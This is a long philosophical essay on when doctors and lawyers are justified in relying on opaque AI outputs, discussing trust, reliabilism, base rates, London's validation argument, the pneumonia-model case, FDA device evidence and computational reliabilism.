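# When Is It Justified to Rely on AI Judgements in Medical Diagnosis and Legal Analysis?

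## What it means to be justified in relying on an AI judgement

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now read medical scans, propose diagnoses and answer legal questions. Many are accurate, but the doctors and lawyers who use them usually cannot tell how a system reached a particular answer. Philosophers, clinicians, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about whether a professional may act on such an answer anyway, partly because they use "trust", "explanation" and "justification" to mean different things.

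Suppose a radiologist reads a chest scan as clear. The hospital's AI system then marks a small area of the left lung as probable cancer. She looks again, still sees nothing abnormal, and has to decide whether to call the patient back.

Or suppose a lawyer asks an AI system whether a client can still sue over an old unpaid debt. The system answers that the time limit has passed, expresses no doubt, and gives a paragraph of reasons. The client wants to know whether to drop the matter.

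### Reliance and trust

To rely on a system is to act on its output or to form a belief from it. The radiologist relies on the AI if she recalls the patient because of the flag. Trust is an attitude towards a system or a person. It may or may not lead to reliance, and people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026) drew a similar distinction in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 empirical papers on how people use AI advice. They described trust as largely a matter of perception and reliance as behaviour that an experimenter can observe.

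Philosophers tend to treat trust as more than reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* describes it as reliance "plus some extra factor", though philosophers dispute what that factor is. The usual sign of it is the possibility of betrayal. When an alarm clock fails, its owner may be disappointed, but the clock has not betrayed anyone. On one influential account, from the philosopher Annette Baier, the extra factor is goodwill. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) concludes from this that an AI system, which has no goodwill or motives, is the wrong sort of thing to trust as one trusts a doctor. Ferrario and co-authors defended a notion of "simple trust" in medical AI, which they tied to spending less effort on monitoring it. *Data over dialogue* (2025) replies that this begs the question, because the only reason they give for redefining trust this way is that it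 makes AI trustable.

This dispute about betrayal and goodwill matters little to the radiologist, who could settle it and still not know what to do about the scan. Holm (2023) observes in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* that talk of trust in this debate mostly stands in for the separate question of whether a clinician has good enough grounds to use what the system produces.

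Experimenters have their own standard, appropriate reliance, which means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will do well without relying on it appropriately, because that person is merely complying. Appropriate reliance is judged by results, so it can differ from justification in a single case. A doctor can have excellent reasons to accept an output that turns out to be wrong, or can reject a wrong one on a whim. Over many cases the two should converge, and a supposed justification that left doctors no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones would be hard to defend.

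### Justified belief and justified action

A belief is epistemically justified when the believer holds it on a proper basis; being true is not enough. Acting on a belief is normatively justified when it is right to do so, given what is at stake and who is affected. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) argues that a reliable algorithm can provide epistemic justification, and that epistemic justification is necessary but not sufficient for normative justification. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a clinician who is justified in believing an algorithm's diagnosis that a patient has cancer, but is not thereby justified in giving chemotherapy.

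Values account for much of that gap. Holm imagines a patient, Hannah, for whom a treatment would be very bad because it would end an activity central to her life. Statistics about the treatment's success don't include that fact. An action can also be justified when the belief behind it is weak. The radiologist need not believe that her patient has cancer to recall him for a second scan, since a modest chance may be enough when the scan is cheap and the disease is deadly.

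The boundary is less clear in practice. Véliz and colleagues note that a diagnostic algorithm may contain assumptions about what counts as a healthy body, and that a treatment recommendation may conceal judgements about pain or length of life. Some philosophers also think that high stakes raise the standard for knowledge, a view called pragmatic encroachment. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) explains this view with a well-known example. A man drives past a crowded bank on Friday, remembering that it opens on Saturdays. If a late deposit would cost him only a small fine, he seems to know that the bank will be open, but if it would be disastrous, he seems to need to check. Critics answer that the stakes change what he should do but not whether he knows. On either view, he should check when the stakes are high, and so should a doctor.

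### Opacity, explanation and understanding

The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process" at that time. The process is essentially opaque to the person if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements.

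On this definition, opacity is relative to a person and can have different causes. Durán and Jongsma report the researcher Jenna Burrell's distinction between opacity from corporate or state secrecy, from the user's lack of technical training, and from the scale of machine learning. The lawyer may face all three at once. A court order could end the secrecy and a programming course could provide the training, but neither would enable a person to trace the computation. The definition also doesn't settle whether she may rely on the answer. AI revives an old question, which Humphreys mentions, about whether users of scientific instruments must know what happens between input and output to know that the display is accurate.

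Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds no consensus on "interpretability" and "explainability", the terms used for the proposed remedies. Some writers make interpretability a precondition of explainability, some reverse the order, and others use the words interchangeably. Here, an explanation is an account of why a system gave this output and not another. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow directly. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) gives the example of a sparse decision tree, which reaches its result through a few branching questions. A post hoc explanation comes after the output, from a separate method or text, and may not match the actual computation. An example is a heat map, which colours the parts of a scan that supposedly mattered most to the output.

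Understanding is the user's grasp of how facts depend on one another, which lets them say what would change if one of those facts were different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics who can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the rest. The lawyer may know from a good source that the claim is out of time without understanding why. If she does understand, she might add that a written acknowledgement of the debt would have restarted the limitation period.

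A feeling of understanding is poor evidence of actual understanding. The same entry cites the psychologist Frank Keil's finding that people often think they understand how a helicopter achieves lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly wrong. It also matters whether a person understands the subject or the AI system. A radiologist may understand lung cancer thoroughly without understanding the AI system at all, and an explanation that helps with one may not help with the other.

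### Reliable processes and accessible grounds

Externalists hold that whether a belief has a proper basis can depend on facts outside the believer's awareness. The best-known version of this view is process reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. On his account, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that yields mostly true beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Goldman observed that bad ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking and guesswork, often produce falsehoods, while perception, memory and good reasoning usually produce truths. He did not specify exactly what share of the beliefs must be true, only that it must be well above half and need not be all.

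Internalists reply that the believer must have access to the grounds for the belief. On the most common version, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, the person must be able to access whatever supports the belief by reflecting. Their favourite example is Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant invented by the philosopher Laurence BonJour in 1980. Norman has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. He comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks this belief is plainly unjustified, even though a reliable process produced it.

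The radiologist would be in Norman's position if her AI system were excellent but she knew nothing about it, including its test results and its record on earlier patients. A simple reliabilist would call her belief in the flag justified, but few hospitals would agree. Suppose instead that she has read a careful study that greatly overstates how well the system works because of an error she could not have detected. Internalists can say that her belief is justified and that she is unlucky. Simple reliabilism implies that her belief was never justified, which seems harsh.

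Some externalists respond by adding a further condition that Norman fails. Others point to cases where reliability without reasons seems good enough. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan describes Nour, a young woman of Arab descent who comes away from a friendly dinner convinced that the host is racist. She cannot say why, but she has picked up real cues, and Srinivasan holds that she knows he is racist. Experienced doctors sometimes spot a sick patient in much the same way.

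Pure externalism, though, gives little guidance to a professional deciding whether to use a system. Schmidt and Blatt argue that nobody can check from outside their own perspective whether a process is in fact reliable, so a responsible user needs reasons to think that it is. Those reasons need not concern the system's inner workings. The radiologist can read and cite a published trial, and an internalist could accept her reliance on an opaque system because of it. Anyone who also demands an explanation needs a further argument.

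Schmidt and Blatt also insist that the process that produces a belief includes the person who forms it. In their example, a robot's screen displays "door, 100%". A novice takes this as beyond doubt, while someone who knows the system's limits is more careful, so the same display can be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another.

### What an accuracy figure means for one patient

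Reliability has to be measured, usually with more than one number. Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears. The base rate is the share of tested people who have the disease.

Suppose that a system has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and that 10,000 patients go through it.

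| | 20% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 2,000 | 100 |
| Rightly flagged | 1,900 | 95 |
| Wrongly flagged | 400 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 16% |

The last row is the number of correct flags divided by all flags: 1,900 out of 2,300 in one column and 95 out of 590 in the other. The system is 95% accurate in both columns, but the number of healthy people differs. When the base rate is low, there are so many healthy people that wrongly flagging 5% of them produces more false flags than correct ones. At a base rate of 1%, more than 99.9% of clear results are correct, but a useless system that cleared everybody would also be 99% accurate.

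The radiologist's own reading changes the figure again, because the relevant base rate is now the rate of cancer among scans she has already read as clear. Suppose 20% of her patients have cancer, and her own sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Of 10,000 scans, she will read 7,400 as clear, and 200 of those will be from patients with cancer. If the system's mistakes are independent of hers, it will flag 190 of those 200, along with 360 of the 7,200 from healthy patients. When the system flags a scan she has read as clear, it is therefore right about 35% of the time. That is far too low to justify believing that the patient has cancer, but it is a strong reason to look further.

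The arithmetic exposes a difficulty for reliabilism called the generality problem. The process that produced the flag on her screen can be described as this system, as this system in a clinic with a 20% base rate, or as this system on scans that she had cleared. The share of true judgements differs with the description, and a reliabilist needs a way to decide which description determines whether she is justified. The calculation also assumes that the system errs as often in her hospital as it did in testing, which may be false if the patients or scanners differ.

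### How diagnosis differs from legal analysis

Doctors can often check a diagnosis against later facts, such as a biopsy result or whether the patient falls ill. With enough of these results, a hospital can calculate sensitivity and specificity. But developers often test systems against labels supplied by other doctors, so the measured accuracy is partly agreement with experts. And, as Véliz and colleagues point out, overtreatment is hard to identify when a surgeon removes a tumour that would never have done harm.

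Legal answers are harder to score than medical diagnoses. Some are matters of record, such as whether a cited case exists or what a statute says. But competent lawyers disagree on many of the questions clients pay for, and a court's ruling may be overturned on appeal. The right answer also depends on place and date. A time limit for suing can differ between England and Scotland, and a new statute can make last year's correct answer wrong. The lawyer therefore learns less about her client's problem from an AI's score on test questions than the radiologist learns about her patient from a clinical trial.

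A legal answer also comes with reasons, which the lawyer needs because she has to present an argument to an opponent and perhaps to a judge, who must in turn give reasons for the decision. She can check those reasons right away by reading the statute and the cases, without knowing how the system works, while a radiologist cannot look up whether a shadow is cancer and can only order another test. However, the lawyer's check covers only the written argument, and the system may have reached its answer in some other way.

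### The rival views

The Validation View, as Holm calls it, is that a clinician is justified in using an opaque system's output once the system has passed the safety and reliability tests that medicine applies to drugs and devices. Computational reliabilism is the view that belief in the output is justified if a reliable system produced it, and that evidence of reliability comes from how people built, checked and have used the system. What Holm calls the Explanation View requires that the professional receive an explanation that lets her understand why the system gave its output. Another view, specific to law, is that a legal judgement must rest on the right reasons, so a correct answer is not enough.

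## The view that tested accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London published the best-known defence of the Validation View in 2019. He argued against requiring a medical AI system to explain its answers, or at least be simple enough for people to follow, before doctors use it. London thought that this requirement rested on a misunderstanding of medicine and that meeting it would lead to deaths.

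### Medicine without mechanisms

The demand for explanations is appealing because a doctor who consults a human specialist can ask why he favours one diagnosis and whether he considered some other finding. London traces the expectation that experts can explain their judgements to the ancient Greek idea of a *techne*, a productive skill with a theory behind it, and his modern example is structural engineering. An engineer who designs a bridge knows how the loads, materials and site affect whether it will stand. She can calculate how a design will behave and tell the town paying for it which features are necessary and which are a matter of taste. Her explanations deserve weight because engineers have fairly complete knowledge of the causes involved.

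Doctors often prescribe treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they understood its mechanism, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. They relied on evidence that patients improved. London cites Aristotle's example of a person who knows only that chicken is healthy, and who does more good than someone who knows that lean meat is healthy but not that chicken is lean.

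A false theory can be worse than none. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. Oncologists also gave women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by a transplant of their own bone marrow to replace what the drugs had destroyed. This treatment had the support of a plausible account of how the drugs worked, but trials discredited the treatment too. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They developed cancer and died at higher rates than the control group, and the investigators stopped the trial early.

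Doctors' own judgement is also opaque. The patients in a clinic often differ from those in the trials, so a doctor adjusts for age, other illnesses and much else. She may be unable to say what information she used, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. London concludes that in medicine, careful testing is usually a better reason for reliance than an explanation. But he accepts that theory can support a decision in fields where people understand the causes well, such as bridge building.

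### The price of a less accurate model

If testing is the better basis for relying on a system, then choosing a less accurate one because people can follow it means accepting avoidable errors. Suppose that 2,000 of a hospital's patients have a disease. A system with 95% sensitivity would miss 100 of them, while a simpler system with 90% sensitivity would miss 200. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance of some benefit that outweighs the extra missed cases.

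He also doubts that interpretability is worth making sacrifices for. Interpretability could mean that people can make sense of a decision afterwards. They can do this for human decisions and for many AI outputs, but an explanation given afterwards may not be the real reason. It could also mean that a person can work through every step of the calculation. This is not possible for deep learning systems, which pass data through many layers of connected nodes, but neither is it possible for most human decisions or for a rule-based model with enough rules.

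London's critics argue that doctors may misread or ignore an accurate system they cannot follow, so a less accurate one that they use well might help patients more. This is a good objection to judging systems by accuracy alone, but a weaker one to London's view, because he wants trials that measure what happens to patients. Those trials would include the effects of doctors' mistakes in using the system, and if patients did better with the less accurate system, his argument would favour it.

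### The pneumonia models

The standard example in this debate comes from a project that began in the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts its history. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

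The project also tested a system that produced rules people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Without that care, they would have been at much higher risk. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the treatment that had lowered their risk.

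The researchers saw that the rule-based system ranked asthmatics low and inferred that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern, although London describes the ranking as the neural network's. They knew several ways to repair that fault, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but worried about faults they had not found. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment, and the networks might then have rated them as safe to send home. So the project went ahead with logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct it by changing one number.

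Two decades later, Caruana's team returned to the problem with a more flexible model that people could still read. It adds up a separate score for each feature of the patient, and for a few pairs of features:

log-odds of death = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a graph that a doctor can inspect. A patient with an average risk of about 10% has a total score of about −2.2, and one extra point raises the risk to about 23%. The new model learned the asthma pattern again, but the team can remove it by setting the asthma graph to zero or redrawing it. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they too received earlier or more aggressive care. The original project had missed both patterns.

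Caruana's team takes the case as an argument for models that people can read and edit. London thinks the model correctly predicted what its data allowed it to predict, which was a patient's risk of death given the care that hospitals normally provide. It looks biased only if it is taken to predict the risk without that care. The problem extends well beyond asthma, because every patient's outcome in the data depended on treatment. London recommends working out what a dataset can be used to predict, testing the model on that, and using it for nothing else. The pneumonia model might, for example, help to find patients who are at high risk despite standard care and might need more.

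Caruana (2022), in the lecture *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, accepts part of this view. The slides describe the original model as correct for actuarial use, meaning it would suit a health insurer, but say it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. They add that learning such patterns raises a model's score on a test set. Test records from the same hospitals would also show asthmatics surviving, so the model would score well for predicting it.

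So London's remedy depends on someone noticing that the tested question differs from the one doctors will ask. A trial in which the model decided admissions could have exposed the mistake, but only after sending some asthmatics home. Inspecting a model before the trial is safer, which gives developers a strong reason to build readable models, if only to check the data. It is a weaker reason to require an explanation for every doctor who uses the finished system, because researchers found the asthma rule by inspecting a model, and doctors need not repeat that work.

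The case also casts doubt on the assumption that readable models are less accurate. The readable model that Caruana's team tested in 2015 had an AUC of 0.857 on the dataset they used, slightly better than the other four methods in the comparison and about the same as the earlier neural networks. Caruana says in his lecture that the trade-off no longer holds for tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as ages and test results). *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) likewise urges developers to build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. When a readable model is just as accurate, London's argument about missed cases gives no reason to prefer an opaque one.

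But a chest scan is not tabular data, and even a readable model can be hard to understand when it is large. Caruana and colleagues built one to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms, too many for experts to examine carefully, so the team sorted them by importance and looked at the top few for each patient. They also warn that readable models can lead people to treat correlations as causes, a danger London stresses too.

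### What London requires

London requires much more than a high test score. Developers and regulators should state the uses for which a system has been shown to work, just as a drug's label lists the conditions it treats, and should discourage other likely uses. Developers should test the system on several datasets that reflect the variety of real patients and settings, and find where it becomes unreliable. Before doctors use it in routine care, a prospective trial, which follows patients from the time the system is used, should compare it with standard care on clinically important outcomes. Hospitals should then keep auditing its accuracy as their patients and practices change.

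On these terms, when the system flags a scan the radiologist read as clear, she needs to know more than its accuracy. She needs to know whether it was tested on patients like hers and as a check on a radiologist's own reading, and whether using it that way improved those patients' outcomes. If the developer tested it only on adults, she has no validated basis for relying on it for a child.

London also appeals to such limits to answer the fear that opaque systems will let experts impose arbitrary decisions on patients. Anyone can check whether a hospital is using a system for a purpose that trials support, even if nobody can follow the computation. The argument is harder to apply to law because many legal answers are hard to score.

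### Whether interpretability is the right thing to ask for

The philosopher Maya Krishnan makes a more general case in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a given technical feature makes an algorithm interpretable. People also usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination. If so, it is better to pursue those aims directly, because treating interpretability as the problem rules out other solutions too early.

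For example, a hospital can check a system for discrimination by comparing its error rates for different groups of patients, without knowing how it computes anything. Justification is more difficult, but Krishnan denies that an account of the computation would supply it. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary, also titled *Against Interpretability*, she compares such an account to a person who, when asked for the reasons behind an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. The description might be true and complete and still give no reason to accept the answer. Krishnan does not claim that her case for abandoning the concept of interpretability is decisive. Her argument also allows for cases like the pneumonia project, where reading a model was the most practical way to find a dangerous pattern.

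Da Silva, who also defends non-explainable medical AI, replies to a political argument for explanations made by the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure. Maclure holds that people are owed public reasons for decisions that affect their vital interests, so organisations should have a legal duty to explain their algorithms' decisions. Maclure accepts that human reasoning is often opaque, but points out that courts, appeals and administrative reviews make up for it.

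Da Silva answers that medicine already has such institutions and that they can also review opaque tools. Ethics boards approve studies, regulators review safety and effectiveness, public health systems assess what to fund, and professional guidelines tell doctors when to use a product. Together they can give a patient reasons for using a tool without explaining how it works, as they do for lithium. Da Silva defends this position at least for lower-risk tools. For systems that keep learning, Da Silva wants stricter evidence before approval and regular outside audits afterwards.

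This leaves explanation methods with a supporting role. Da Silva imagines a tool that performs well on varied populations, continues to do so on new data, and gives patients better long-term results than the average doctor did before. An auditor then applies SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to an output, and gets a bizarre result. Da Silva would investigate the result but keep the tool in use. That seems right if the evidence is as good as in the example. The defence is weaker where institutions approve tools on poor evidence. Da Silva admits that this sometimes happens, but replies that it also happens with drugs and other devices, and that the institutions should be reformed.

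### How far an AI system resembles a drug

Much of this reasoning depends on the comparison with drugs. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that the comparison fails when a doctor has to choose a treatment for a particular patient. A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it works, but she knows that her patient has unstable moods, what sort of people took part in the trials, and how many of them improved. When an opaque system recommends a treatment, she can't tell which facts about her patient led to the recommendation. Chan would allow such systems only when the doctor can confirm the suggestion independently, as a writer does with a spellchecker, or when the patient's situation is so desperate that there is little to lose.

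The contrast is smaller than it looks when a system has been tested in a good trial. The radiologist can find out who took part, how often the system's flags were right, and whether her patient resembles the participants. The lithium prescriber has the same kind of knowledge. Chan's point is stronger when a system combines scattered data to recommend a drug for an illness that the drug's trials never covered. But London would not permit reliance there either, unless a trial had tested that kind of recommendation from the system.

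In *Lost in digitalization*, Stier (2026) finds a different flaw in the comparison with drugs. A drug's mechanism stays the same even when nobody knows what it is. Some AI systems are locked after training, but adaptive ones keep changing after regulators approve them, which creates what regulatory scholars call the update problem. Stier expects future decision-support systems to be adaptive. Even a locked system may draw on new kinds of data that its developers never tested.

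The difference is real, although a drug's effect can change even when its composition doesn't. Antibiotics stop working when bacteria become resistant, and doctors find this out by continuing to test. Stier also argues that success in a population of patients doesn't show that a system will succeed for a particular patient, and that this gap matters more when nobody understands the algorithm. But a lithium trial leaves the same gap, and lithium's mechanism is also unknown, so if the gap made it wrong to rely on AI, it would count against relying on lithium too.

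The most serious difference is in the evidence that developers collect. Drug companies normally have to show in clinical trials that a new drug helps patients. To sell most AI devices in the United States, developers only have to show that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, and they often test it on stored scans or records. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared. Data from randomised trials were reported for only 6 of them, and patient outcomes for 3.

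Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) got a similar result from a larger count in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, which covered every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial.

| Main measure in the 34 trials | Trials |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure | 28 |
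| Workflow, such as time saved | 3 |
| Patient outcomes, such as death, serious illness or quality of life | 3 |

Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and 3 of the trials. The researchers found trials mainly through links in the FDA's summaries, so they probably missed some, but only a large number of missed trials would change the overall finding.

Accuracy on stored data is a poor measure of patient benefit, because a correct flag helps a patient only if the doctor acts on it and the treatment works. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, says that stored and observational data are enough to build a model and initially validate it, but not to establish whether it is clinically useful. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review of systems in live use, finds that they change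 what clinicians do, but finds much weaker evidence that they change patient outcomes.

Clinical testing may also be linked to fewer failures on the market. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. This is weak evidence that the studies caused the difference, because there were only 43 recalls and devices that combined software with hardware had a far higher recall rate than software alone. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimated that a typical device's risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped widely.

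A defender of the Validation View can accept all of these findings, which show that developers have not run the trials London asked for. Explanations would not replace those trials, since a doctor can know why a system flagged a scan without knowing whether patients live longer when radiologists use it. But by London's standard, doctors who rely on most of these devices lack the justification he describes, so anyone who holds his view must object to much of current practice.

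Updates pose a harder problem for this view. A trial can take years, and a developer may release several new versions in that time. Hospitals can insist on a locked version and audit each update, but they cannot repeat the whole trial every time. Someone then has to judge whether the old results apply to the new version. The old accuracy figures cannot settle that, because the judgement depends on what the developer changed and how it checked the change. Computational reliabilists call this kind of evidence a reliability indicator.

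## The view that accuracy must be backed by evidence about how a system is built and used

Computational reliabilists want reliability indicators even when a system has an up-to-date accuracy figure. They agree with London that nobody has to understand the computation. Both ask for more than a test score, but London mostly adds further testing, while computational reliabilists add evidence about the people and methods behind the system.

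### Origins in computer simulation

The theory began with scientific simulations. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) started from the fact that no human can check every step of a large simulation. If justification required such a check, nobody could justifiably believe the results. They therefore looked for evidence outside the computation and adapted Goldman's process reliabilism to simulations.

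They named four sources of evidence for reliability:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations its designers had in mind, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis, which examines whether several different models give the same result. If they do, the result is less likely to come from one model's simplifications.
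- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.
- Expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek consider this rather weak on its own, because an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

They also departed from Goldman by requiring anyone who calls a checking method reliable to give reasons. One of their examples is a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, which needs random starting positions. If the random-number generator is faulty, the results are worthless however good the rest of the program is. Each method therefore needs support from another, and they admit that they cannot say where the chain ends. Similarly, a hospital can check the developer's validation study, then the labels in that study, then the doctors who supplied the labels, but it has to stop checking at some point.

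Because the theory demands reasons, it does not treat the beliefs of Norman, the clairvoyant who has no evidence of his gift, as justified. This demand also makes the theory less externalist than its name suggests. Ferrario and Loi (2022) point out in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* that an internalist can accept the theory.

### Durán's two definitions

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the theory to machine learning and contrasts it with justification through transparency. Its main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers. Researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19.

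On the transparency view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached it, and the person has reasons to believe that account is correct. The researchers could point to a graph linking baricitinib to proteins that help the virus enter cells.

According to computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A system is reliable if its outputs would be true, or scientifically valid, most of the time across an appropriate range of cases, so a perfect record on a hundred easy scans would not be enough. Durán adds that, to achieve this reliability, people must have specified, coded, implemented and maintained the algorithm in accordance with a range of reliability indicators.

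One of Durán's three types of indicator is the technical performance of algorithms, which includes error rates but also how developers collected the data, chose the design and dealt with faults. In diagnosis, developers can compare an algorithm's prediction of how a disease will progress with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease. Bad practice counts against a system, as in Durán's example of Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to stop a software fault from causing a catastrophe. An inspector could have found these problems before anyone was hurt, when the machine's record still showed no sign of them.

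Another type, computer-based scientific practice, concerns whether the system uses sound concepts and knowledge from its field. A diagnostic system needs some definition of health. Normal ranges for bodily measurements are easy to code, but Durán notes that a community that considers blood transfusions harmful may regard anyone who has had one as unhealthy. For the lung-scan system, it matters whether the "cancer" labels in the training data came from biopsies or from another radiologist's opinion. The expertise behind a system can also be specific to one place. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer diagnoses and treatments, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best diagnosis. The doctors may sometimes have been wrong, but a hospital in Seoul would have had good reason to investigate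 before relying on the system.

Durán's remaining type is the social construction of reliability, meaning the debates and checks that lead scientists, doctors and the public to accept or reject a system. His examples are more modest than the name, which may suggest that a system becomes reliable because people agree that it is. After the baricitinib announcement, other scientists warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses. The researchers largely accepted the concern, set out the conditions under which BenevolentAI was reliable, and changed the algorithm. For a diagnostic system, the equivalent would be radiologists at other hospitals trying it on their own patients and publishing the tumours it missed.

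The same types of evidence would help the lawyer handling the old debt. She could ask how often the system cites cases that don't exist, whether its developers built it to distinguish between jurisdictions and between old and current law, and whether other lawyers have found mistakes in its answers. Because legal answers are hard to score, she may depend on such evidence more than the radiologist does.

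Durán does not say how to weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict. A developer might offer a hospital a system with excellent test results but refuse to say where its labels came from. The theory gives the hospital good questions to ask but no way to calculate whether the system is reliable. Durán accepts this, and describes any judgement of reliability as provisional.

### The face classifier

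Durán's main argument against relying on accuracy alone concerns a neural network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang built in 2016. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people with no criminal convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network used facial traits, such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth, to label each face "criminal" or "non-criminal".

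Durán takes the face classifier's AUC of 0.954 to mean that it classified faces correctly about 95% of the time. Strictly, AUC measures how well a classifier ranks cases, not the share it labels correctly, but the score is impressive on either reading.

Wu and Zhang also retrained the network with randomly assigned labels to check whether it had merely memorised accidental features of the data. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance level. They tried to allow for differences in lighting, angle and clothing. Later they changed the network's architecture, retrained it and got the same accuracy. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

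Durán denies that this justified them in believing that anyone was a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and on disputed theories about the social and psychological causes of crime. None of that knowledge went into the network, and no psychologists or legal experts helped to design it. Developers can also produce high accuracy by choosing convenient data and tuning the settings. The classifier does well on some technical measures, but it has almost no support from the scientific study of crime.

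This verdict is puzzling, because the theory defines a reliable system as one whose outputs are mostly true. One defence is that Wu and Zhang did not test an appropriate range of cases. The random-label check suggests that the two sets of photographs differed, but it does not show how. If the people in one set smiled more, the network might have told the sets apart by the curve of the mouth, and it would then fail on new photographs of the same people with different expressions. Durán himself doubts that the network would be as accurate on a larger and more varied dataset. London could reach the same verdict, because nobody had validated the network for judging suspects.

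Durán also makes a stronger claim, that the output would lack scientific merit however accurate it was. He compares it to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well but misdescribed how they moved. But somebody who only wanted to know where Mars would appear next month had good reason to use Ptolemy's tables. A radiologist is often in a similar position, because she wants to know whether the patient has cancer and can leave the theory of tumours to others. If accuracy across all the relevant cases isn't enough, reliability must mean more than producing mostly true outputs, and Durán does not clearly define what else it means. The first defence is better, since it relies only on the missing criminology being a strong sign that the network's success will not last.

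### Whether understanding comes back in

Even on the weaker reading, someone needs to know about crime to see what is wrong with the classifier. Computational reliabilism therefore still requires someone to understand the subject, but that person need not be the user. Someone involved in building or checking the lung-scan system has to know enough about cancer to judge whether its labels and data are suitable.

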